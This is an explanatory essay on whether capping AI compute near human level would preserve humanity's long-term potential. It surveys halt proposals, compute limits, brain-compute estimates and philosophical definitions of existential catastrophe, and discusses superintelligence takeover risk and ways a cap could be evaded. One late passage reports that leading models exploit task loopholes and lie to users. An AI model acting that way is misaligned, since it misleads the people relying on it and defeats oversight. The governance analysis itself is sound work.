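# Would Halting AI Compute at Human Level Preserve Humanity's Future Potential?

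## The proposal to stop at human level and the claim made for it

A compute halt is an enforced worldwide limit that stops the computing power available to artificial intelligence (AI) from growing past a set level. One version sets that level at about the point where AI reaches human level, meaning it does about as well as a capable person across most intellectual work. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field and that supporters of a halt fear nobody could control. They claim that stopping at human level would both keep humanity safe and preserve what it could later become. A halt could achieve only the first of these if it kept everyone alive but left them with little further to hope for.

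### Compute, and why governments could limit it

"Compute" is the calculation that computer chips do. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure its rate in FLOP per second. Modern AI uses a great deal of compute because developers train a system rather than write its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The outputs are useless at first. The developer runs the network on an example, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

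That process is training, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for models such as the GPT series and Claude. He estimates that the same work would take around a billion years if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break.

Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training did, and the model's owner can run many copies at once. A limit on training therefore stops new models from appearing but doesn't stop the use of existing ones. Inference can also improve a model's ability, because models do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering. Aguirre estimated that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test whose questions competent people answer in 10 to 100 seconds.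 A cap on training alone would not prevent such gains, and Aguirre would cap both the total compute behind a model's output and the speed at which the model runs.

The three technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms (the methods by which a network learns). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute the easiest input for governments to regulate, because they can detect its large-scale use, deny it to particular users, measure it, and monitor the few companies that make the chips.

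Only a handful of firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can fabricate AI chips, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence. The piece is part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German optics firm, Zeiss, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by a group of researchers in the Indian newspaper Mint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a technically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

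The finished chips are also hard to hide. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them, and each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a big site uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off as much heat. Satellites can find such buildings. A government might put one inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators, but Yudkowsky and Soares calculated that powering even 10,000 chips would take roughly a tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take twenty.

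Governments would have firm control over compute, but compute is only an indirect measure of the risk they want to limit. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models, such as military ones, could do serious harm with little compute.

### Who proposes a halt, and where each would draw the line

Several plans for a pause or ban would stop AI at quite different points, though people often speak of "the pause" or "the ban" as if there were only one.

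Aguirre's proposal comes closest to a halt at human level. He would prohibit superintelligence and also full artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no individual person can do. He would allow many less capable systems, including general ones "at human but not superhuman level", provided they remain tools under human control. His compute caps are a hard stop against superintelligence, but he concedes that a cap would probably not prevent disruptive AGI unless governments set it quite low. To prevent disruptive AGI, he relies on strict legal liability and licensing for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. The prohibition would last "at least for a while". Humanity might later choose to build something more powerful, but deliberately, as a whole, and with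 a scientific understanding that it now lacks.

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute and explicitly ban human-level AI. Its limit therefore falls just short of the level that Aguirre would permit. Member states would review the threshold every year, and an international agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes some related proposals that would let a single international laboratory continue above the limit but not companies or individual states.

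Researchers at MIRI would deliberately stop earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China keep today's AI applications running but halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They argue that such a system might set off a feedback loop that produces far stronger AI within months or a few years. They set their training limit below the scale of some models already in use in 2025, because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and they think a limit set too high would be far worse than one set too low. They would also restrict research into better algorithms. The halt would last until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, and that could take decades.

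Yudkowsky and Soares go further. Since nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, they write, preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they propose forbidding superintelligence and any activity that materially advances toward it. They intend even this halt to be temporary. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that monitoring could not last forever and that the world will need some other way out. They suggest that making humans smarter could help to solve alignment.

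Two proposals from 2026 would limit AI without necessarily stopping it at human level. Researchers writing in Mint propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. They think the pause could hold for a decade or more. It would fix AI at whatever level it had reached when the pause began. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that these limits could rise as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by how well a model predicts text. The limits would therefore be above human level and would not be defined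 by compute.

Only Aguirre's plan and the global compute cap, then, aim at a line near human level, and an argument for one line often doesn't support another. If the MIRI agreement worked, nobody would have to live alongside human-level machines. A halt at human level would allow these machines and their benefits, but it would be harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, explains that limits on training no longer suffice once catastrophically dangerous systems exist. It proposes that governments also monitor inference, even on small clusters of chips.

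Governments might also end up halting AI at human level without having planned to. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in case leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm.

The November 2026 forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra, which it calls the strongest public model, at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, AI outperforms top human experts at roughly 210. By a looser standard, AI had already reached human level, since Aguirre classed leading models as competitive with an average person in early 2025.

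### The claim as an argument

Supporters seldom spell out the whole chain of reasoning. Aguirre says that people can get almost everything they want from AI without AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, reject the choice between racing ahead and letting civilisation fade out on one planet, and say that other routes lead to a future just as bright. To get from remarks like these to the conclusion that a halt at human level preserves humanity's future potential (the range of good long-term futures still open to it), one needs five premises:

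1. Limiting compute holds the capability of AI near human level.
2. People stay in charge alongside AI of that level.
3. People accept the halt for as long as it must last.
4. What humanity gives up during the halt, it can regain later or is not essential.
5. Enforcing the halt does not itself close off good futures.

If researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, a fixed compute limit will delay superintelligence but not prevent it. The delay may be valuable, but superintelligence might then arrive when people believe they are protected from it. Aguirre himself expects compute caps to become harder to maintain over the years, and says they may need tightening as algorithms improve.

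If people cannot stay in charge alongside human-level AI, a limit set at human level is too high, however carefully it is enforced. Aguirre thinks such AI might be manageable because the world already more or less manages a great many clever people with aims of their own. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but he also lists where it fails: a machine does not tire, its owner can copy it together with everything it has learned, and it runs faster on more chips. If those differences make human-level AI unmanageable, the lower limits that MIRI's researchers favour would be the ones worth defending.

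How the halt ends depends on public acceptance. Without it, the limit would lapse at a time nobody chose, possibly when unused chips and methods would allow a sudden jump in AI capability. Aguirre names the pressures that would otherwise carry AI past human level, including rivalry between developers and users' fear of falling behind. A treaty would not remove these pressures. In a 2026 open letter, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace development deliberately (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter is some support to build on, though asking for the means to slow down is a much smaller commitment than accepting a halt for decades.

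The premise about what humanity gives up can hold in two ways. The first is that humanity can later regain what it gives up, which requires the halt to end. The second is that humanity can do without it, which would hold even if the halt were permanent but requires a view about which futures are worth having. All four of the main proposals describe a temporary halt, so they rely on the first. If neither holds, humanity survives with a much smaller future than it might have had. If it lost most of its potential, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

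Last, enforcing the halt would involve inspectors in data centres, a register of chips and legal bans on certain research, all of which would be useful to a government that wanted to rule without challenge. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they judge the risk smaller than on the present course. If they are wrong, humanity could still lose its future potential, through authoritarian rule rather than advanced AI.

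The conclusion needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all hold at about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). They are not independent, and some make others less likely, since enforcement strict enough to hold capability down for decades is also harder for people to accept and more dangerous in the wrong hands. The argument claims that a halt would preserve humanity's potential, but a halt that fell well short of that could still be better than no halt.

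## What humanity's future potential means

Suppose a halt has a small chance of ending well and otherwise lasts forever. It preserves all of humanity's potential if potential means the best future people could still reach, but it may destroy most of that potential if the term means the average value of possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. Philosophers have mostly addressed the meaning of potential indirectly, by defining existential catastrophe, an event in which humanity loses its potential.

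### How philosophers define existential catastrophe

The idea of humanity's potential comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, he wrote, but it would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress for good would be an existential disaster even if nobody died.

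Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The extinction must be premature to count, because humanity will die out some day whatever it does. The word "desirable" makes the definition depend partly on values.

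Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, a state in which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

| Class | What happens | Where a halt might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | The outcome that a halt aims to prevent |
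| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A halt that never ends |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value, and cannot put this right | A halt that ends badly, or no halt at all |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Too late for a halt to matter |

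Permanent stagnation can result from a collapse without recovery, endless cycles of collapse and recovery, or what Bostrom calls plateauing, in which progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. His example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent compute halt would be a mild version of this. He also counts a civilisation as mature if it could quickly and easily develop the technologies it lacks. People who knew how to build superintelligence safely but chose not to might therefore have lost nothing by his standard. But a halt at human level would begin before anyone had that knowledge.

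The shortest definition comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He explains losing potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which may contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions leave it unclear whether an event is an existential catastrophe if it shrinks humanity's potential without quite eliminating it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people would have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent extinction. But if humanity does escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt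 and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes, and losing the last hope of escape would be another. An escape would be what they call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

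Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines this into "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(extinction)]

where E(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90 per cent for α but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

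Greaves also distinguishes the event that causes a catastrophe from the event that reveals it. In one of her examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but its subjects don't know this and still hope to overthrow it. The catastrophe happens at the takeover, and people only learn of it later. Similarly, if the agency enforcing a halt became impossible to remove, humanity would lose its potential at that point, even if everyone still believed the halt was temporary.

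Whether a halt counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the threshold. A halt that reduced humanity's expected value by half would be a borderline case for Greaves if her threshold, α, is 50 per cent. It would not be for Ord, who leaves his threshold vague but means that very little potential remains. A forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that such terms draw people away from analysing expected value. The objection is fair here, since a halt that reduces expected value by 49 per cent is hardly better than one that reduces it by 51.

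### Three readings of "potential"

On the best-future reading, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. It can never rise, because a future that is impossible now cannot become possible later. Greaves rejects this reading for two reasons. First, almost nothing becomes impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. Second, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling would not reduce potential on this reading, although it would almost certainly prevent people from reaching the best possible future. Someone who defends a halt because a later generation *could* lift it is relying on this reading.

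On the expected-value reading, which Greaves prefers, potential falls whenever good futures become much less likely. This reading accounts for how likely the halt is to end and what state humanity would be in by then, but it requires probabilities that nobody knows well.

Greaves considers a variant in which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it possibly can. She rejects it, since many catastrophes, including permanent dictatorships, are catastrophes precisely because people will not act that well. The variant would not help in judging a halt because it would overrate a halt and the alternative equally. It assumes that governments imposing a halt would lift the limit at the right moment and never abuse their powers, and that without a halt, developers would build superintelligence with perfect care.

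On the options reading, potential is the range of futures humanity can still choose from. A comment on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* credits this idea to Daniel Dewey and objects that an objective count of options would reduce to physical quantities, such as how many particles people control and how many ways they could arrange them. The raw number of options does seem the wrong measure, since a billion slightly different ways of ruining the world are worth less than one way of saving it.

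Bostrom has a better version, in which people should preserve and if possible improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, because they may not yet know which outcomes would count as a great success. For this they need better judgement, better coordination between countries and more technology, and they must get these without corrupting their values. He doubts that the shortest path is always the best one, because some technologies may doom any civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination. That is an argument for a temporary halt. But a halt also holds back technology, and it leaves humanity better placed only if judgement and coordination improve in the meantime.

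When judging a halt, it makes sense to count a good future as open only if people have a realistic chance of reaching it through their own choices, and to measure the whole range of such futures by its expected value.

### Two halts in numbers

The best-future and expected-value readings can conflict in either direction. The two examples below use invented numbers, with 100 as the value of the best future and 0 as the value of extinction.

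Suppose the best future is worth 100 points, extinction is worth 0, and going on without a halt gives a 60 per cent chance of the first and a 40 per cent chance of the second. The expected value of going on is then 60. A halt prevents extinction but has only a 30 per cent chance of ending in the best future. Otherwise it lasts for ever, and humanity gets a modest future worth 10. The expected value of the halt is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. Humanity loses nothing on the best-future reading, because a future worth 100 is still possible, but on the expected-value reading it loses 23 of its 60 points, or 38 per cent.

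Halting is better than continuing only if the chance that the halt ends well is above about 56 per cent. With α at 50 per cent and continuing as the baseline, halting is an existential catastrophe if that chance is below about 22 per cent. Between these two figures, halting is a mistake but not an existential catastrophe.

Now suppose that continuing is far more dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance of the best future, worth 100, and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10. A permanent halt rules out the best future but gives a 75 per cent chance of a good future worth 40 and a 25 per cent chance of extinction from other causes. Its expected value is 0.75 × 40 = 30. On the best-future reading, the halt looks like a catastrophe because it lowers the value of the best possible future from 100 to 40. But it triples the expected value, so in Cotton-Barratt and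 Ord's terms it is an existential eucatastrophe.

Someone who accepts all of these numbers could still choose wrongly by treating every existential catastrophe as equally bad. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He classes permanent stagnation as such a catastrophe, so in the second example halting has no chance of an acceptable outcome, while continuing has a 10 per cent chance. Maxipok would therefore favour continuing, although halting has three times the expected value. Bostrom warns that the rule is not absolute, and it fails in this case.

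He might reply that no permanent halt could be worth as much as 40. By his estimate, the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives over the next billion years, but minds running on computers across the reachable universe could live the equivalent of at least 10⁵² lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a future confined to Earth is worth almost nothing compared with the best one. The second example therefore works only for someone who thinks that a good life for billions of people on one planet achieves a large share of what matters. People who agree on all the facts may disagree about a permanent halt only because they disagree about this.

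### Whose potential

"Humanity" could mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*, or that species together with its descendants, however much they change. Bostrom uses the word still more broadly, for all Earth-originating intelligent life, meaning life that can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. Greaves adds that this life should be sentient, meaning capable of feeling. A post written for Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity does not exclude its successors.

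The case for a halt is strongest if only *Homo sapiens* matters. On that view, humanity's potential ends when the last human dies, whatever machines do afterwards, and a halt that keeps people alive and in charge preserves most of that potential.

A permanent halt gives up more potential if our descendants count as part of humanity. The descendants Bostrom has in mind include enhanced humans and whole-brain emulations, which are copies of human minds running on computers. A strict limit on compute might prevent large numbers of emulations from ever existing. Bostrom thinks permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

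Under the broadest meaning, replacement by machines would not obviously destroy humanity's potential, since a successor species might carry it on. Much depends on what the machines are like. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a rich and capable future in which unconscious machines have replaced people and nobody is there to enjoy it. Greaves thinks an AI takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AI is both intelligent and sentient. She allows that even an AI without feelings might create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

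The broadest meaning also includes human-level AI, which supporters of a halt tend to overlook. Such AI would have language, science and technology, so it would be Earth-originating intelligent life under Bostrom's definition. A halt at human level would then limit the development of some of the beings whose potential it is meant to preserve. Supporters can answer that a safe delay benefits these beings too, but a permanent limit would need further justification.

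### Objections to the idea

Critics argue that "potential" is presented as a neutral measure but depends on a contested view of what is good. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies, argues that any definition of existential risk based on lost value ties the field to a particular group's values. It proposes studying how humanity might go extinct separately from the ethical question of whether extinction or a given form of society is good or bad.

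Bostrom acknowledges that the concept depends partly on value judgements, but he argues that people with very different values have reason to protect humanity's future. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees that future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Others may want to honour what their ancestors passed on, or to satisfy the strong preferences of people alive today. Greaves points out that the only existing definitions free of value judgements are about extinction, and these leave out permanent tyranny.

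These replies work well for extinction and tyranny, which almost everyone opposes, but less well for a permanent halt that leaves people content. Bostrom can define stagnation without a value judgement, as a failure to reach technological maturity, but he needs one to show that stagnation is bad. A person who cares about justice, family and a liveable planet may not think humanity has failed if it never settles other galaxies.

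The idea of potential can also seem to neglect people already alive. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide is by definition not an existential risk under Bostrom's typology, because it strikes only part of humanity. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. The reviewer notes that Ord himself once took comfort in the thought that destroying humanity might not be bad at all, since merely possible people cannot suffer.

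On genocide, Bostrom answers that calling a disaster endurable for humanity does not make it acceptable or minor. In his papers, how much a delay matters depends heavily on whose interests count. In 2013 he wrote that even a delay of several million years before humanity makes the best use of its resources would be "brief". But in 2002 he had written that if a desirable future has to include the people alive now, a perfectly smooth transition to an advanced civilisation 80 years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died first. He left the choice between these views open. The second view does not necessarily count against a halt, because uncontrolled superintelligence could kill the same people much sooner.

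William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, argues in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that humanity could survive and still fall far short of the best it could achieve. A society might be rich, free and peaceful but lose most of the possible value through a single lasting moral mistake, perhaps in how it treats animals or digital minds. He calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future will be if it does. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best one, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best future's value. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10 per cent, but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent.

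With these numbers, a halt that raised the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent would raise the expected value from 8 to 9 per cent of the best future. That gain would disappear if the halt also reduced the value of the surviving future from 10 per cent of the best one to less than 8.9 per cent. Rigid institutions or a habit of suppressing research could easily do that much damage. A halt could also do far more good than improving the chance of survival, if people used the time to settle how they should treat new kinds of minds or share resources in space.

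One reply to MacAskill is that survivors, unlike the extinct, can correct their mistakes. But he thinks advanced AI could help institutions entrench their values indefinitely, which could make some mistakes permanent. That risk gives some support to a halt before such AI exists. A halt at human level may come too late, though, because machines that can do the work of loyal officials and soldiers might be enough to keep a regime in power.

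### A 50-year halt, an endless halt and a tyranny

A 50-year halt that ends as planned is not an existential catastrophe under any of the main definitions. By Bostrom's later standard, it is a very short delay. However, something else might destroy humanity during the halt. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, which comes to about 4.9 per cent over 50 years. If going on at once had a 60 per cent chance of success, the halt would need to raise that chance to about 63 per cent to offset this risk. Those who count only people now alive would judge the halt more harshly, since someone aged 40 at the start would be 90 when it ended.

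Whether a comfortable halt that never ends counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. For Bostrom it does, because it is permanent stagnation, however happy people are. Ord's account is less clear, because a pleasant world is not a dystopia, yet most of humanity's potential might be gone. For Greaves, and for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the answer depends on how much value the world keeps and how likely better futures were before the halt.

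H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, defended a similar future in a post, describing a world without AGI in which humans remained the dominant species for more than 10,000 years and everyone grew up, aged and died within about a century. H.F. asked why people could not accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter machines seriously. In January 2024, after discussing the post with others, H.F. no longer thought that stopping technological progress permanently was realistic.

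Bostrom also doubts that any plateau could last. He argues that the longer one continues, the more likely humanity is to either break out towards maturity or collapse. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it will crash when the fuel runs out, so it would do better to burn more and escape the Earth's gravity. The comparison holds only if stopping uses up something that humanity cannot replace. A halt might instead give people time to prepare, as if the rocket were still on the launch pad.

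An endless halt may also have no single moment of catastrophe. Governments could renew a temporary limit every ten years, each time for good reasons, until nobody seriously expected it to end. Greaves notes that never settling space is naturally a non-event, although an event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. Similarly, each renewal might reduce humanity's expected value by only a small fraction, even if all the renewals together removed most of it. Someone who checked only whether the next renewal was a catastrophe would therefore never find a reason to end the halt.

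A halt enforced by a lasting tyranny is the clearest failure. Suppose that humanity's expected value was 60 before the takeover, that life under the regime is worth 2, and that the regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling, after which humanity would recover its earlier prospects. The expected value is then 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 2, or about 2.6, so humanity has lost 96 per cent of it, even though the best possible future is unchanged. If the regime had an even chance of falling, the expected value would be 31 and the loss 48 per cent, just under the looser of the thresholds that Greaves suggests. Bostrom warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone could bring about permanent stagnation or flawed realisation under a repressive regime, so a halt that prevented extinction in this way might only replace one existential catastrophe with another.

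## What counts as human-level compute, and why stop there

Governments that wanted to halt AI at human level would first have to define "human level" in a way inspectors could check. They could estimate how much calculation a human brain does and allow machines no more than that. They could use existing AI as a guide to cap the compute that developers may use to train and run a model. Or they could ignore compute and measure what each model can do. These methods put the limit in very different places, and none of them shows whether human level is the right place to stop.

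### How much compute a brain uses

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent.

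Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He thinks each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain.

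This range assumes that learning and the brain's other forms of signalling, such as slow chemical messages, don't add much. Carlsmith thinks they probably don't, because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary firing. He may be wrong, since one very detailed model of a single neuron suggests the whole brain might need 10²¹ FLOP per second. On the other hand, much of what neurons do may be noise or duplication, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch to make it efficient. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

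Carlsmith checked the range by scaling up from a part of the brain whose work computers can roughly reproduce. A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to match a person's speed of about ten images a second. He then guessed what share of the brain does this kind of work and how much more compute a network would need to do it as well as a person. His middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Similar estimates based on the retina range from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

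Physics provides another check. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. Several experts told Carlsmith that matching the brain takes far less. The limit isn't strict, however, because the brain may not work by operations of that kind. Carlsmith also looked briefly at estimates based on how fast the brain moves information. One was 10¹⁴ or less and another was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he vetted neither.

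These rates can be roughly converted into chips. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200s.

| Estimate for one brain | FLOP per second | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Central | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.1 |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10 |
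| Level that Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A data centre with 200,000 H100s does as much calculation as 200,000 brains on the central estimate, or 2,000 on the high estimate. A government that took the central estimate literally and allowed each AI system one brain's worth of compute would limit each system to a single chip. That would stop most of today's AI, although a single chip running today's software is far from able to do everything a person can.

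Governments can't use the brain figure to decide where to put a limit, because it describes hardware that would be enough if the software were as good as the brain's. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer. He also warns that chips often sit idle for lack of data, so a real computer would need enough memory and fast enough connections as well as processing speed.

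We also can't tell from the rate at which a brain runs how much compute it takes to train its equal. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP, or from 10²² to 10²⁶ across Carlsmith's main range. Training a machine to match it could take more, because children start with what evolution built into them and machines tend to need far more practice. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, trained on about five million games, more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

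### Caps on training and running AI

People who have proposed specific limits have based them on existing AI. Aguirre would start by capping the total compute behind any output of a model, including training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He chose 10²⁷ because it was above the compute of any AI system at the time, and he would change it as people learned more about how ability grows with compute.

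Scher and colleagues at MIRI would set the limit a thousand times lower. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could put together a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight begins | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²² FLOP |
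| Ban begins | 10²⁷ FLOP, counting training and use | 10²⁴ FLOP of training |
| Limit on hardware or speed | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for each model | 16 H100s or the equivalent outside monitored sites |

The two plans differ so much because Aguirre means his caps only as a backstop against superintelligence, while MIRI's researchers want a margin of safety. Aguirre's speed cap equals 100,000 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate and 1,000 on the high one, so it is far above human level unless the brain uses far more compute than Carlsmith thinks. MIRI's researchers also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by then might be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

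Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Those figures are four and five times the MIRI limit but less than a hundredth of what Aguirre would allow. Aguirre estimates 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the GPT series and Claude, which is 10 to 100 times above the MIRI limit and 10 to 100 times below his cap. Estimates for the most advanced models are less certain because developers publish little about them. Governments would need the kind of reporting Aguirre proposes just to find out how close the leading companies were to a limit.

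The MIRI chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. By Aguirre's conversion, 16 H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where runs start to require approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where they are banned. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement much more easily than the ban.

Neither set of figures marks human level, and any fixed figure will correspond to more and more ability as methods improve.

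### Measuring performance instead

A developer can add up the compute for a training run before it starts. Measuring ability directly might be better in principle, since ability is what governments want to limit, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a limit on performance would often catch a model only after someone had built it. Aguirre calls it a "dangerous road" to develop systems first and then decide whether they are deeply unsafe, because their owners will have spent a fortune and will want to use them, and other people will want to steal them.

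A performance limit also has to specify which kinds of performance it covers. Scher and colleagues, writing for a 2026 conference, note that reasoning models can solve hard exam questions and that some large technology companies credit AI with a substantial share of their code. Yet people can still trick leading models fairly easily into producing what their developers tried to prevent, and the models tend to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Most employers would not keep someone who did these things, however well that person did on exams. Recent models have also improved more in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, than in writing or philosophy.

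An average can hide this unevenness. Suppose 100 is the human level in each of two fields, and a model scores 160 in mathematics and 40 in managing a long project. Its average is 100, but it is well above human level in mathematics and well below it in project management. Training a new version with ten times the compute might raise the scores to 200 and 60, but no amount of compute would make both equal 100 at once.

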